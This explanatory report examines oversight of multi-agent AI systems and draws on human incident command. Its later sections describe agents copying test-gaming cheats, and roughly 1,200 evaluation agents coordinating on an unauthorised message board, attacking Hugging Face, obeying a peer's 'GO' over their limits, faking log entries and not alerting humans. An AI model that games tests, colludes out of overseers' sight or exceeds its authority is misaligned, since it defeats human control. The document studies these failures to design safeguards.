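*Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (Masters, Vellanki and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "manager agent" that breaks a goal into tasks, assigns them to people and AI agents, and monitors progress. This research proposal would put an AI agent above some of the humans. AI agents that direct only other agents, called orchestrators, already exist on a large scale. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) reports that the AI model Kimi K2.5 learned to direct up to 100 subagents, and that its successor can direct 300. It also found that orchestrators in training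 can learn bad habits, such as sending nearly all the work to one subagent. None of the research it reviewed explicitly trained an orchestrator to decide when to stop.

### How to arrange a group of agents

Independent agents work without communicating, and software collects their answers at the end. Subagents under one orchestrator report only to it. Peers have no superior, so they read one another's answers, argue for a few rounds and settle on a result. A hybrid has an orchestrator but also lets subagents message one another, as happened when a network subagent sent its proposed fix to another group.

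In a layered team, supervisors also have supervisors. In the payments company's chart, people fill the top two layers and orchestrators are below them. *Organizational Principles Enable Collective Intelligence in Embodied AI* (2026) argues that the layers should depend on the mission and the available agents. In its approach, either a human expert or an AI model designs a new hierarchy for each task.

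Groups of peer agents are the hardest to predict from tests of a single agent. NERDS (2026), a research group in Copenhagen, describes an experiment in which randomly paired copies of a model earned a reward for choosing the same word. Some groups settled on a word that their members tended to avoid when choosing alone. Larger groups were more predictable, but the size needed to make the outcome effectively certain ranged from two agents to about ten thousand.

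### When an orchestrator helps

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) is the broadest comparison of these arrangements. It tested a single agent, independent agents, agents under one orchestrator, peers and a hybrid, but no deeper hierarchies. It used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, which gave 260 combinations after leaving out a model its developer had withdrawn. Every arrangement had the same tools and a matched computing budget, so a team couldn't score higher just by doing more work.

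| Task | One agent | Independent agents | One orchestrator | Peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% | 61% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 32% | 35% |
| Common office tasks | 63% | 56% | 62% | 66% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 44% | 51% | 49% |
| Crafting objects in the game Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% | 33% |

*Average share of tasks completed successfully*

Financial analysis splits easily into parts. One subagent could read news about regulation while another read company filings and a third assessed the effects on the business. Crafting in Minecraft, by contrast, is a sequence in which each step depends on the last. A single agent made a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall. For the same task, an orchestrator sent one subagent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that all the agents could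 already see, so only the third subagent's work was necessary.

Based on this evidence, the payments company should let orchestrators divide up the log reading but give a database restart to one agent. The sixth set of tasks, which agents did by typing commands into a computer, was the most similar to handling an outage because it included system administration. An orchestrator's team completed 28% of those tasks and a single agent completed 34%, though with only 20 tasks per combination, the gap could easily be due to chance.

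Teams rarely helped once a single agent could complete more than about 45% of the tasks. Of the study's results, this one held up best under the researchers' statistical checks. The newest models in the study were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are now well behind the best. Current models can do more alone, so teams may be worth using only on harder work than the study tested.

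The researchers' formula picked the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations held back for testing, compared with 20% for guessing. It was much worse at predicting how well a given arrangement would do, explaining only 37% of the variation in success. The study tested at most nine agents at once. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), a separate study of app development, found that each agent used the fewest tokens in groups of about eight, and that coordination took up a growing share of the work in larger groups. Neither result is strong evidence about how a group of 60 agents would perform.

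### How errors spread

| Arrangement | Average success | Turns per task | Spread of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 47% | 7 | 1.0 |
| Independent agents | 37% | 11 | 17.2 |
| One orchestrator | 46% | 28 | 4.4 |
| Peers | 48% | 26 | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | 45% | 44 | 5.1 |

The last column, from the same scaling study, estimates how much extra work coordination failures cause compared with a single agent. It doesn't mean that independent agents make 17 times as many mistakes. Failed tasks rose by a factor of about 1.3 at most, and the spread of errors didn't significantly predict success once the researchers accounted for other differences. The figures suggest that agents without a supervisor waste much effort, but they are weak evidence that an orchestrator prevents disasters.

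An orchestrator helps by comparing subagents' answers before combining them. In 16% to 25% of cases, single agents left out an important fact they had already established, compared with 8% for teams with an orchestrator. Coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, occurred in 2% of cases under an orchestrator, 3% among peers and 12% in the hybrid. ICS lets people share information in any direction, but among agents that freedom seems to cause more coordination failures.

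Orchestrators also make their own mistakes. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) catalogued 1,702 records of agents failing to coordinate. In 1,379 of them, a supervisor or another step that combined the agents' answers chose badly, left a conflict unresolved or made an error worse. In 348, the supervisor failed to ask the right follow-up question or make sure a correction was kept.

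If the company can afford its best model for only some agents, those should probably be the subagents. In the scaling study's web research tasks, strong subagents under a weak orchestrator did better than weak subagents under a strong one, with all three developers' models.

### Borrowing from human management

*The New Science of Managing Agents* (Lattimer, Chong and colleagues, 1 December 2026) proposed a field called agent management science, which would test ideas about human organisations on AI agents. It started with groupthink. Agents that work together on a mathematical proof tend to settle on one line of reasoning too early, while agents that work apart can't build on one another's progress.

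The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol 23 of the hardest problems from a collection of research-level mathematics. Independent agents solved eight (35%), a team of four solved 13 (57%), and an organisation that worked in phases solved 18 (78%). The phased organisation first explored alternative ideas, then had a team check each promising answer. The sample is too small for the exact percentages to mean much, but solving ten more problems than the independent agents did is a large gain from reorganising the same model.

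In another test, the same ten agents worked either as one group or as separate teams. The better structure depended on the task, and choosing it raised performance by up to 13 percentage points.

All of these results measure task success, not human control. A group of agents can solve more problems while becoming harder to understand or stop. That may not matter much in mathematics, where a person can discard a bad proof, but it matters more for actions that can't be undone, such as restarting a database. To measure control, researchers could change the commander's aim halfway through a task and count how many agents were still pursuing the old one ten minutes later. They could also give a stop order and time how long the last subagent took to stop.

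### Letting an AI supervisor step in

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested AI supervisors more directly. It used a simulated online shop built for the study, in which agents paid compensation for late deliveries, handled product recalls and recorded damaged stock. The tasks contained traps, such as an outdated policy or two customers with the same name.

An AI supervisor followed each run and saw every irreversible action, such as a refund or an email to a customer, before it happened. It could let the action proceed or, once per run, replace it with another. Of the 87 runs, 62 were heading for failure and 25 for success, but the supervisors did not know which.

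After an intervention, the researchers restored the shop to its exact state before the agent's action, made the supervisor's change, and let the original agent continue from there in five separate runs. They then did the same with the agent's own action. The agent might have recovered by itself, so the difference in success between the two sets of runs shows what the supervisor added.

| Supervisor | Failing runs in which it stepped in, of 62 | Gain in success on failing runs, in percentage points | False alarms, of 25 good runs |
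|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 | 45.5 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 | 43.5 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 | 35.5 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 | 32.9 | 8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 | 30.6 | 3 |

Every supervisor intervened in nearly all the failing runs, but roughly half to two thirds of those runs still failed. The supervisors were much better at noticing trouble than at fixing it. This is a good reason for the payments company to have an AI supervisor hold a suspicious action and call a person to look for the right repair, though Canale and Soulis didn't test that arrangement.

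False alarms would matter more in ordinary work, because most runs would be going well. Suppose the company's agents complete 1,000 jobs and 50 are heading for failure. A supervisor with Gemini's false alarm rate of 8% would flag about 76 of the 950 good jobs, and one with GPT-6 Luna's rate of 32% would flag 304. If the first supervisor also flagged every bad job, people would have 126 jobs to check. At 10.8 minutes per careful check, five people would need about four and a half hours to check those jobs, compared with 36 hours to check all 1,000. The supervisor would save a great deal of work even though most of its alarms would be false. However, 25 good runs are too few to estimate these rates precisely.

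The two best supervisors also wrote the most before each decision, at about 5,900 tokens for Gemini and 8,700 for DeepSeek, compared with 1,000 for GPT-6.1 Sol. At 47 tokens a second, the top speed that Long and colleagues cite for a programming agent, their checks take two to three minutes. In a calm hour, a person can answer the company's agents about as quickly. But the company can run many AI supervisors at once, so a surge of requests needn't create a queue.

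A model that is good at correcting past failures may be less effective at supervising live runs. When Canale and Soulis showed GPT-6.1 Sol the same 62 failed runs afterwards and told it they had failed, its corrections raised success by 45.2 points, close to the best of 13 models. Its supervision during live runs raised success by only 30.6 points. It tended to step in early and make the agent read another document, which did not stop the agent from making the same mistake later. Of the four models tested both ways, only GPT-6.1 Sol showed a statistically significant gap, but a company that chose a supervisor by how well it explained old failures could have chosen the worst one.

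The supervised agents were all small models making honest mistakes in one simulated shop. A stronger agent's mistakes could be harder to spot, and the results can't show how a supervisor would cope with agents that hide their actions or learn to cheat from one another.

### When two checkers miss the same thing

The company could add a second AI checker to catch what the first one misses. Suppose each checker misses 10% of dangerous actions. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the same action 10% × 10% = 1% of the time. If they always miss the same actions, both miss 10%, and the second checker adds nothing. Between those extremes, for two checkers that each miss a share *p* and whose errors have correlation *r*, the share that both miss is

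*p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*).

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured such correlations by having AI models judge which of two answers was better. Ten judges built from small, freely downloadable models had an average correlation of 0.21, so they were worth about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, were far more accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance.

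| Correlation between the checkers' errors | Dangerous actions that both miss, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 10 |
| 0.21 (the small models) | 29 |
| 0.56 (the three leading models) | 60 |
| 1 (identical errors) | 100 |

Using a second checker from another company may not help much. On one set of questions, leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as three Gemini models did. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found more similar errors between models from two families than between two sizes of the same model. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found that mixing families lowered the correlation between models' errors but did not remove their shared blind spot.

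A weaker second checker can be more useful than a stronger one if its mistakes differ from the first checker's. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of a leading model and a small one had a correlation of only 0.07. If the second checker misses 34% of dangerous actions, roughly the small models' error rate, and its errors have that same correlation with the first checker's, the two together miss about 44 dangerous actions in 1,000, compared with 60 if the second checker is another leading model. However, the weaker checker would probably raise many more false alarms, and the study tested models on choosing the better of two answers, which is a different task from spotting a dangerous action.

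Other evidence is more encouraging. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), three leading models checked the work of AI agents, and their errors overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on programming. In ReplayRCA, 41 of the 62 failing runs came from an agent that used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and the same model was one of the two best supervisors. A model can apparently catch some mistakes made by another copy of itself when it is used only to look for them.

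Since the overlap varies so much, the company should measure it by giving both checkers the same planted mistakes and counting how many both miss. It can also add a check that doesn't use an AI model, such as a simple program that compares the number of payments before and after a restart. That program can fail too, but a convincing explanation from the agent won't affect its result.

### How summaries lose bad news

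Suppose the commander wants to know whether it's safe to restart the main database. A subagent reads the log of last night's backup, and the answer passes through three reports.

| Source | Message |
|---|---|
| Backup log | Finished at 02:14. Copied 45 of 48 tables. Skipped because locked: payments, refunds, sessions. |
| Subagent to orchestrator | Backup finished at 02:14, with warnings about three locked tables. |
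| Orchestrator to database specialist | Backup finished at 02:14. Minor warnings. |
| Database specialist to commander | We have last night's backup. |

The commander approves the restart, and the company loses payments that it has no copy of. Nobody lied, but the subagent left out which tables were missing, so the orchestrator couldn't tell that the warnings were serious, and the specialist saw no reason to bother the commander with warnings that seemed minor. The specialist was human, so replacing the orchestrator with a person wouldn't necessarily have got the warning to the commander.

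Even if each of the three reports keeps an important warning 90% of the time, there is a 96% chance that at least one of ten such warnings gets lost.

*Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) found losses of this kind when it tested models on facts such as the publication years of books and countries' growth rates. A single agent could search the web itself, while an orchestrator had to rely on subagents and saw only their final answers. On older facts, a single agent and an orchestrator that delegated every question were equally accurate, at 77%. On facts too recent for the models to have learned in training, which include almost everything that matters in an outage, the single agent scored 75% and the same orchestrator 66%. An orchestrator that could choose when to delegate scored 64% on the recent facts.

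In one case, an orchestrator told a subagent to get growth figures from the World Bank's website. The site blocked the subagent, the subagent didn't report this, and the orchestrator kept sending requests that failed in the same way. In another, a subagent reported that a novel was published in 2016, but the orchestrator believed it was from 2022 and concluded, "Subagent is wrong." So an orchestrator can also reject unwelcome information that a subagent does report. Stojanovska and colleagues instructed subagents to report failed searches, but this helped only a little.

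Orchestrators can also leave out details when they delegate work. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), orchestrators passed programming work to a subagent that had only the information in each message. In 29 of 292 attempts, the orchestrator had a required detail but never passed it on. On tasks that involved checking compliance with rules, those attempts scored 0.18 on average, and the rest scored 0.44.

Telling agents to report bad news has worked poorly, so the company should use software to copy errors, skipped steps and failed checks directly from the logs into every report up the chain. The commander would then have seen "Skipped because locked: payments" under the specialist's reassuring sentence. To avoid flooding the commander, the software could do this only for work that affects irreversible actions, or send only the most serious warnings directly to the commander, bypassing the orchestrators.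 *DiLLS* (2026) describes a display that summarises a group's work in layers and lets a person open the original log beneath each summary.

People also have to read those logs sometimes. Every ten minutes, the software could pick one report at random and show a person the log behind it. If an orchestrator were omitting bad news from one report in five, an hour of these checks would have a 74% chance of catching at least one omission.

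## What happens when agents organise themselves outside the chain of command?

Spot checks can reveal bad news that was lost on its way up the chain of command, but they are much less useful against agents that have started working together outside it. People organise themselves this way in most disasters and often save lives. AI agents have begun to do it too. In the best-documented case, about 1,200 agents were in contact, and investigators found none that told a human about it.

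### Freelancing and roll calls

Freelancing at a fire is dangerous partly because nobody else knows about it. A firefighter who breaks a window without telling anyone can feed air to the fire while another crew is inside. If the building then collapses, the commander may not know the firefighter was there. RVFCA, an association of fire chiefs, bans freelancing and requires everyone at an incident to know whom they report to and to stay in contact with that supervisor.

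Fire services also use a roll call, the personnel accountability report, to establish the location, status and condition of every crew (Reeder, *Fire Training Drill*). Lehi City's *Accountability PAR* (2024) recommends one every 20 minutes, at important stages of the work, and immediately after a catastrophic event. The regular interval limits how long someone can be missing unnoticed. A national standard quoted by Howard County, Maryland, requires the commander to know what each crew is doing as well as where it is.

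### Unplanned groups in disasters

Disaster researchers view unplanned action much more favourably. Russell Dynes and Enrico Quarantelli, sociologists who helped found the Disaster Research Center in 1963, classified the groups that respond to a disaster by whether their tasks are old or new and whether their structure is old or new.

| | Usual tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Existing structure | Established: police direct traffic | Extending: a building firm clears rubble |
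| New structure | Expanding: a charity's local branch takes on hundreds of volunteers | Emergent: neighbours dig people out of a collapsed house |

Emergent groups tend to form when people see a need that no organisation is meeting. Dynes objected to emergency planning that copies the military because it treats these groups as a problem to control rather than as people officials could coordinate with. Members of the public helped to carry casualties from Manchester Arena. A strict hierarchy would have kept these helpers out, and the casualties they carried would have waited longer.

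Neighbours who dig through rubble without orders are helpful in large part because they have the same aim as the emergency services.

The payments company could see all these kinds of change in one morning. An orchestrator that starts ten more subagents is expanding its group, and log readers that begin drafting notices to shops are extending theirs. The network subagent that sent another group a fix and the subagents that began acting on it form an emergent group. This group might end the outage early, but whether the commander should welcome it depends on whether its agents still pursue the commander's aim. Recent experiments give some reason to doubt that they would.

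### How cheating spreads

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting some once in each round. Each agent got a programming problem and a set of tests. One test had the wrong expected answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it passed the faulty test anyway, for example with code that recognised the test and returned the wrong answer.

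Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' code, and software labelled each entry "accepted" if it had passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The cheat spread without anyone ordering it, through the ordinary information sharing that ICS allows.

Agents seem to treat the label as permission. Among agents that had seen no cheat, those that had read that code passing the visible tests would be accepted cheated in 30 of 68 cases, compared with 4 of 68 for those that had not. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected", probably because the record also gave them a method that worked. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw the record cheated.

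Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. In each network, one planted agent always cheated, and every agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But on one of the problems used in the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating, especially when they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat was unlabelled, but 82% did if it was already marked as accepted in the record. In another experiment, where agents could see one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 cheated when nobody warned them, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two.

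Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This result doesn't justify assuming that one developer's agents won't cheat, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. Four fifths of the agents in Vaid's own experiments used a single OpenAI model. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and most of the experiments began with a planted cheat.

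At the payments company, an agent whose fix doesn't bring failures below 1% could stop counting payments that time out. If that turns the dashboard green and other agents can see how, they may well do the same. The company should remove the trick from the shared notes, though nobody has tested whether that stops the spread. Replacing the agents that saw it looks more promising. In Vaid's experiments, after seeing a cheat accepted, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem in the same conversation. Among fresh agents that had only their predecessors' notes, 39% cheated, close to the 32% among agents that had never seen a cheat.

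### The Hugging Face incident

Vaid's agents mostly copied one another. In July 2026, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI built something much closer to an organisation. OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 of them made contact on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Two staff members of the independent evaluator METR and the chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research investigated what the agents had done and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

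Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible as set, and most aimed to learn how the evaluation would score them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board.

Several roles emerged within days:

- A coordinator took over from an earlier agent that had the same task, after receiving its notes. While active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that could be traced back to it.
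- Owners ran particular projects or looked after shared files. When one owner went silent, another agent announced a countdown, heard no objection and took over. The owner later came back and thanked it.
- Recruiters persuaded agents that had little time left to run experiments for the group's benefit, even though these would probably ruin the agents' own tasks.

The agents also developed commands, using HOLD to tell others to wait and VETO to forbid a step. An incident commander would recognise the handover, the delegation and the deputy stepping in, but no agent in this structure answered to a human.

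It also had some familiar faults. Agents ignored one another's holds. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for a veto on a risky proposal, then went ahead when nobody replied. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages to prove who had sent them.

The most serious weakness was in how agents handled authority. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because it recognised its next step was unauthorised. Another agent wrote GO and set a six-minute deadline, and the first carried on, reasoning that "GO authorization" had arrived. It should have treated a message from a peer only as information. Some agents refused to take part, and one gave up a plan to email an outsider after another agent vetoed it. But more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in.

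### Almost no agent thought of telling a human

Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human. They found between three and six, and none of them did it. Some agents thought reporting wasn't their task. Others saw no easy way to report and didn't look for one. A few raised their concerns on the message board, as if the other agents were the proper authority.

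If each of the 1,200 agents had even a 1% chance of alerting someone, independently of the others, about 12 would have done so. But the agents were nearly all copies of one model and could see their peers carrying on, so their choices were unlikely to be independent. A company therefore can't assume that a large group of agents will include a few whistleblowers.

The investigators had only six days at OpenAI, over three visits. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information, though they state that it removed nothing important without saying so. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. Those agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part. The investigators caught errors in the agents' work and expect that others remain, so the search may have missed an agent that considered raising the alarm.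 Their remit didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training.

The incident also doesn't show how often agents in ordinary products would do this. OpenAI ran the evaluation without many of its usual safeguards. It later found that adding the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this evaluation more than a hundredfold.

### A roll call that counts contacts

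The warning sign was whom the agents on the message board were in contact with. An ordinary roll call might have missed the group, because OpenAI had started every agent in it and given each a task, so each could have answered that it was present and at work.

A roll call for agents should therefore establish who gave each agent its current task, which agents it has exchanged messages with, and what it has changed. Software should take the answers from logs that the agents can't edit. Asking the agents isn't enough, because Wijk and colleagues found faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts, though all the faked entries they saw were small-scale.

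Twenty minutes is a long time for agents, as the payments company's 60 agents take 2,000 actions in that time. Even so, roll calls every 20 minutes could have helped in July. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and there would have been nine roll calls by then. Roll calls should also follow any crash, change of commander or change of diagnosis. RVFCA avoids using the radio for roll calls where it can, to keep the channel clear. For the same reason, the software should show the commander only unplanned contacts.

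The commander doesn't have to break up every unplanned group. The subagents working on the network fix could keep sharing what they know but make no changes until the commander puts a person in charge of them or sends them back to their orchestrators. This would delay some useful work by a few minutes.

None of the studies here tested a roll call for agents. The nearest evidence is from OpenAI, which found afterwards that its software for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI had not been running the software on that evaluation.

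### A duty to report

In FIRESCOPE's *Incident Command System*, accountability starts with each individual's duty to understand their own role and its limits. Agents could also have a duty to tell a person when another agent breaks a rule or claims authority it doesn't have. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) argues that whistleblowing by artificial agents should be protected and perhaps compulsory.

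Agents that refuse to join in wrongdoing won't necessarily report it. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work as a team of up to nine agents, all rewarded for the team's result. At several stages of training, they put it in a scenario based on the July incident, in which other agents pressed it to join a cyberattack. It never joined, but the share of runs in which any agent told the human evaluation team fell from 77% early in training to 20%, and eventually to zero. For most of the training, agents considered telling the humans in nearly every run, so they had recognised the problem even when they didn't report it.

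Zarov and colleagues suspect that reporting declined because training never rewarded it, but their experiments can't establish the cause. In a different scenario, where a company wanted its engineers to sign a doctored safety report, reporting to the regulator fell and then largely recovered. Even so, a company that trains agents only on team results should check whether they still report.

A duty to report can also be abused. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) describes simulated markets in which agents could report rule-breakers, and any agent reported was at first removed. Misaligned agents filed false reports against their competitors, and in two of three settings honest agents disappeared almost as fast as dishonest ones. Scoring each agent's reliability, with growing penalties for repeated false reports, made the system much harder to exploit. The payments company's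 agents have less reason to lie because they aren't competing for customers. Even so, a report should lead to a check by a person or at most a pause, never automatic removal.

### A protected route to a human

In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) tested a reporting route with agents from eight models working on nine programming problems with faulty checks. Some agents had a tool for reporting a fault to an independent authority, some had a written policy against cheating, and some had both.

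| | Runs with cheating | Runs with a report |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% | No tool available |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% | 16.4% |
| Written policy | 9.7% | No tool available |
| Both | 5.3% | 26.4% |

Of the 154 reports, 153 correctly identified the fault, and the agent also cheated in only two of those runs. Using both measures did not noticeably raise costs or reduce the number of problems solved. Agents often noticed a fault without mentioning it to anyone. Across all the runs, including some with only a short instruction not to cheat, agents expressed a concern in their reasoning or code comments 44% of the time, but mentioned one in the submitted answer only 12% of the time.

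This is the best evidence that a reporting route can work, but it comes from agents working alone, with no peers urging them to carry on. The instructions also told agents with the tool that reporting was always better than cheating, so Gomez can't separate the tool's effect from the advice's. Two Gemini models still cheated in some runs with both measures.

For a group of agents, the reporting route would need to bypass the orchestrators, and no other agent should be able to hold up a report. The route should also reliably record which agent sent each report, since agents on the message board could impersonate one another. An agent that stops to report risks losing its chance of a passing score rather than a career, so protection should mean that an accurate report of an impossible task counts as an acceptable result. OpenAI is now training its models along these lines. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion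 Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) suggests also giving agents a bounty once an overseer has verified their report. That might encourage reporting, but it could also encourage agents to look for trivial violations.

The report then has to reach someone who can act on it. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know how significant that was. OpenAI has since set clearer rules on when to escalate a concern and who can stop a run. For its most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The payments company's agents would take 3,000 actions in that time, so the company's software should pause the agents involved first, then let a person decide whether to restart them.

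## Would current oversight proposals withstand the known breakdowns?

None of six current proposals for overseeing AI agents would withstand all four breakdowns that have undone human chains of command. Most handle an overloaded decision-maker fairly well. They do worst when everyone involved misunderstands what is happening.

### What the proposals require

The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, accepts that people can't approve every action of a busy agent. Under its principle on human oversight, an agent stops for a person's decision at set intervention points, which depend on how risky, sensitive and reversible the action is. Between those points, people can monitor the agent, review its work in batches, or have other AI systems check it. Agents get more freedom only by performing reliably. When agents delegate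 to subagents or work across organisations, whoever runs the orchestration layer (the software that hands out the work) must keep oversight of the whole chain.

Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, start from the law of requisite variety, which the cyberneticist Ross Ashby formulated in the 1950s. It holds that a controller needs a range of responses to match the range of things that can go wrong. If the payments company's agents can fail in 20 ways that each need a different remedy, and the commander has only five remedies, 15 kinds of failure will go uncorrected. The framework turns this into a condition for deploying agents:

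human capacity × engineered support ≥ variety of agent behaviour.

Engineered support means tools that help a person keep track of more work, such as automatic sorting of requests, summaries, and AI investigators for routine problems. The condition has to hold at the busiest moment, and a company that can't meet it shouldn't deploy the agents. The framework also has an alarm that sends any severe enough warning straight to the accountable executive, so that no supervisor in between can soften it.

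*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into three layers. People in the real-time layer correct individual outputs, those in the systemic layer look for patterns over days or weeks and improve the system, and compliance officers in the third layer enforce the rules. In the paper's air traffic example, the real-time layer has two roles. Front-line controllers accept, change or reject the software's advice about aircraft in their own sector of airspace. Their supervisors watch the workload across all sectors and can split a busy sector or merge quiet ones.

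*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, covers agents that cross organisational boundaries. A single company can control every agent inside it. When several companies have agreed on shared rules, each controls its own agents and relies on the agreement for the rest. On the open internet, nobody has authority over all the agents. For each setting, the report lists possible controls and who could apply them, and leaves the choice to the company.

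Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the only one of the six that is law. It covers high-risk AI systems, so the payments company's agents may well fall outside it. People overseeing a high-risk system must be able to intervene, stop it, and "disregard, override or reverse the output". The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them until December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

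The sixth proposal is Davenport's legal ban on large swarms, which is based on the estimate that a person can follow perhaps fewer than ten agents.

| Proposal | Nobody clearly in command | Warnings not shared | Decision-maker overloaded | Common understanding lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore Consensus principle | Partial | Weak | Partial | Weak |
| CASE | Partial | Partial | Strong | Partial |
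| Controllers and supervisors | Partial | Partial | Strong | Weak |
| Cross-organisation framework | Partial | Strong with shared rules, weak without | Strong | Partial |
| Article 14 | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Limit on swarms | Weak | Weak | Partial | Weak |

These grades are judgements about what each proposal would have changed in the emergencies, not test results. "Strong" means the proposal would probably have prevented the breakdown if people had followed it, and "partial" means it would have helped but left an obvious gap.

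### Who is in command?

The Uvalde school district's policy named a commander, but he barely took command. A proposal that only assigns responsibility on paper could fail in the same way.

Under the Singapore principle, the operator of the orchestration layer is responsible, and that operator is usually an organisation rather than a person. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI clearly ran the system, but an AI coordinator was assigning work on the agents' message board without any human directing it. Applying the principle would only have confirmed that OpenAI was responsible for the agents, which it already knew.

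Gaube and colleagues provide a template for an organisation to record who may do what in each layer. When they filled it in for a company that uses AI to assess job applicants, they found that two designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other. In their air traffic example, they list unclear responsibilities between controllers and supervisors as a risk. The payments company could fill in the template in an afternoon and would probably find a similar gap between its operations lead and its specialists. At Uvalde, however, a completed template would not have shown a problem.

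CASE includes a better check. Only people in particular roles can override the agents, and every three months they practise doing so while someone records how long it takes. A commander who had thrown away his radios would fail that drill. But CASE also has each team fully oversee its own agents, within limits set by the company. This reduces the work done at the centre, but two teams could easily both believe they were in charge of a shared database.

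Reid and colleagues propose tying each agent to a named owner and having an orchestrator pass shutdown orders to its subagents. They would also limit how long each agent can run, in case an order never arrives. The company would then know who answers for each agent. But if its bank's agents were working on the same outage, the company and the bank would still have to agree on who commands the response.

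Article 14 of the EU AI Act gives people the power to stop a system that does too much. That power is much less useful when the response is doing too little, as in Uvalde, where the police chief used it to hold back officers who wanted to go in. A limit on swarms doesn't settle who commands the agents that remain.

### Would a warning reach the people in danger?

The CASE alarm sends warnings up a chain of command, but New York's fire chiefs needed a warning from another department. The police helicopter crews could see that the North Tower was about to fall. A bypass alarm would have gotten their warning to the head of the police department sooner, but somebody there would still have had to call the fire department. The alarm is better suited to a single organization like the payments company, where the commander is above every group that might need the warning.

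An alarm for severe warnings can also fail if an agent decides which warnings are severe. If an orchestrator describes a backup without the payments table as having "minor warnings", the alarm won't go off. The company should therefore tie the alarm to specific facts, such as a skipped payments table, rather than an agent's judgment of severity.

Under the Singapore principle, whoever delegates work must also oversee it. New York's police and fire departments had delegated no work to each other, so this duty would not have connected them. Bengio and colleagues themselves call the governance of systems with many agents a pressing gap.

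Air traffic controllers pass information to one another and to their supervisors as they work. In the systemic layer, experienced controllers also compare problems from different sectors to see whether they share a cause. This is a good model for groups inside one organisation.

The cross-organisation framework is the only proposal designed for separate commands. Companies that share an environment would have to report incidents to one another, keep a joint log that nobody can secretly alter, and monitor all the agents for patterns that no single company can see. They would also agree on definitions of key terms, because a field labelled "authorised" can mean different things in two companies.

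Suppose the bank's agents notice that the payments company is sending some transfers twice, while the payments company's agents see only successful transfers. If the two companies have agreed to share warnings, an engineer can stop the transfers within minutes. Otherwise, the payments company may first hear about the duplicates from angry customers. The agreement needs to set a deadline in minutes for sharing warnings, because New York had only 20 minutes between the pilot's warning and the collapse.

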